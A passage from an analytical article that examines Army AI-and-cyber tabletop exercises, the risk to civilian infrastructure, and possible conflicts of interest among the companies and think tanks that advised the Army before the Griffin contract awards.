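People in several of these exercises found that institutions were unprepared to make decisions. Eubank came away wanting a policy on risk. Harding and Dickson reported a broader gap in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*. When CSIS put US policymakers through a simulated deadly cyberattack, they had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. Games and seminars are fairly good at finding such gaps because the participants are often the people who would make the decisions.

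The exercises differ more in what the adversary attacks. The Army's scenario involved military networks, while Red Kraken targeted ports and commercial software. *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published in October, describes a simulation whose organizers were also worried about civilian targets. They want Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and pressure Taipei without starting an open military conflict.

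This matters even for the Army's own operations, because the Army relies on commercial ports, railways and contractors to move troops and equipment. Even if IRON protected every Army computer, a brigade's ammunition could still be stuck in a congested port. If an attacker altered a contractor's delivery schedule, the Army's own detection tools might not detect the change.

The Army cannot simply put its AI agents on a private port's network. CSIS instead recommends that the government map the commercial software, cloud services and AI systems that support military mobilization, and that federal contracts require safeguards such as backups that nobody can alter, limits on what AI agents may do, and manual procedures for when the software fails. Pugh's plan to have agents audit the Army's vendors could help with some of this, if the vendors agree.

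The Army has given the problem some attention, since its Fort Bragg tabletop included hackers in industrial control systems. AI TTX 2.0 lasted half a day and could not cover everything. The exercises that point to civilian targets are also not entirely independent, since their designers had probably read about Volt Typhoon. Their agreement is a good reason for the Army to investigate the question, but it does not show that an adversary would attack ports before military networks.

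### The companies' interests

The Army had good reasons to ask these companies for advice. Security companies see attacks on many customers, and the developers of AI models know better than most what their products can do. Col. David Bergmann, who manages the Army's cyber warfare projects, called partnership with industry "a national security imperative" when the Army announced the Griffin awards. Harper reported that Bergmann argued private companies drive innovation in AI, cloud computing and cyber operations.

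An executive has little commercial reason to recommend something the Army cannot buy. For example, the military's own staff will have to do a lot of tedious work to catch up on the maintenance that Lt. Gen. Stanton said it had postponed. The executives may well have mentioned this work, since old systems were one of the two problems the Army gave them, but a cloud company profits when a customer replaces its old systems.

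Competitors in the same room can correct one another's exaggerations, but they are less likely to correct one that helps them all, such as an inflated account of the threat. The organizers had also assumed a very serious threat before the discussion began.

#### The organizer

Breaking Defense described the SCSP, which designed the exercise, as independent. The SCSP is independent of the Army, but its founder, Eric Schmidt, used to run Google, one of the participating companies. This connection does not show that the SCSP favored Google, which was not one of the two Griffin winners.

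Breaking Defense did not report who paid for the SCSP's work. CSIS said that its general funding paid for the July game and that the Smith Richardson Foundation supported Harding and Dickson's report. Think tanks also have their own interests. After the July game, CSIS advised Congress to fund more games with AI agents and to work with "nonpartisan think tanks like CSIS" on them.

#### Were the lessons about products?

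Eubank said that none of his 19 notes was a product, which is the Army's best reply to the suspicion that the exercise was a sales event. His remark is some evidence that the executives did more than advertise, though it may only mean that their advertising did not impress him.

But the remark covers only his own notes, and Pugh's office made a separate list. The executives were also talking to a customer, since the Army had already set aside money for new tools.

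A company can also gain a lot from advising on policy. If the Army decides that agents may act without a person's approval, it will need agents that can do so safely, which several participants could sell it. This does not make their advice wrong, but the Army should also seek advice from people who have nothing to sell. The Army Cyber Institute, a partner in the exercise, could have provided it.

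CISA faced a milder version of the same problem in 2024, because it was writing a playbook while the Army was looking for things to buy. CISA's press release quotes people from ten companies, all positive about the exercise or the agency's work, and ends with a disclaimer that CISA does not endorse any company or product.

#### Did attending help AWS?

AWS could have influenced what the Army asked for, or just had longer to prepare. The one-week proposal deadline left little time for any company hearing about the project for the first time.

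Competitors did have some warning, since Pugh had spoken publicly about his plans in April and again in August, just before the request came out. The open standards in the request should also make it harder for one company to lock out the others. But AWS probably heard more detail inside the Pentagon than Pugh gave in public.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchasing, has long encouraged agencies to talk to companies before asking for proposals. It has also generally barred a company that writes the complete specifications for a product from competing to supply it. Offering suggestions for a few minutes in a group of 14 is much closer to an ordinary conversation than to writing specifications. It is unclear how far these rules applied to Griffin, because Bergmann credited "flexible procurement methods" for the Army's speed, and some of those methods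 fall outside the regulation.

Although the Army received more than 100 submissions, a win by one participant is not very surprising in itself. If the Army had drawn two winners at random from exactly 100 applicants, including all 14 participants, at least one participant would have won about 26% of the time. Both winners would have been participants less than 2% of the time.

The real chances were different. Some participants may not have applied, and a company as large as AWS would be a strong candidate in any such competition. But the calculation shows why it matters whether the other winner, World Wide Technology, was one of the two participants who asked officials not to name them. If it was, both awards went to companies that had advised the Army in April; otherwise, an outsider beat nearly all of the companies that took part. The Army could settle this by saying whether World Wide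 Technology was a participant.
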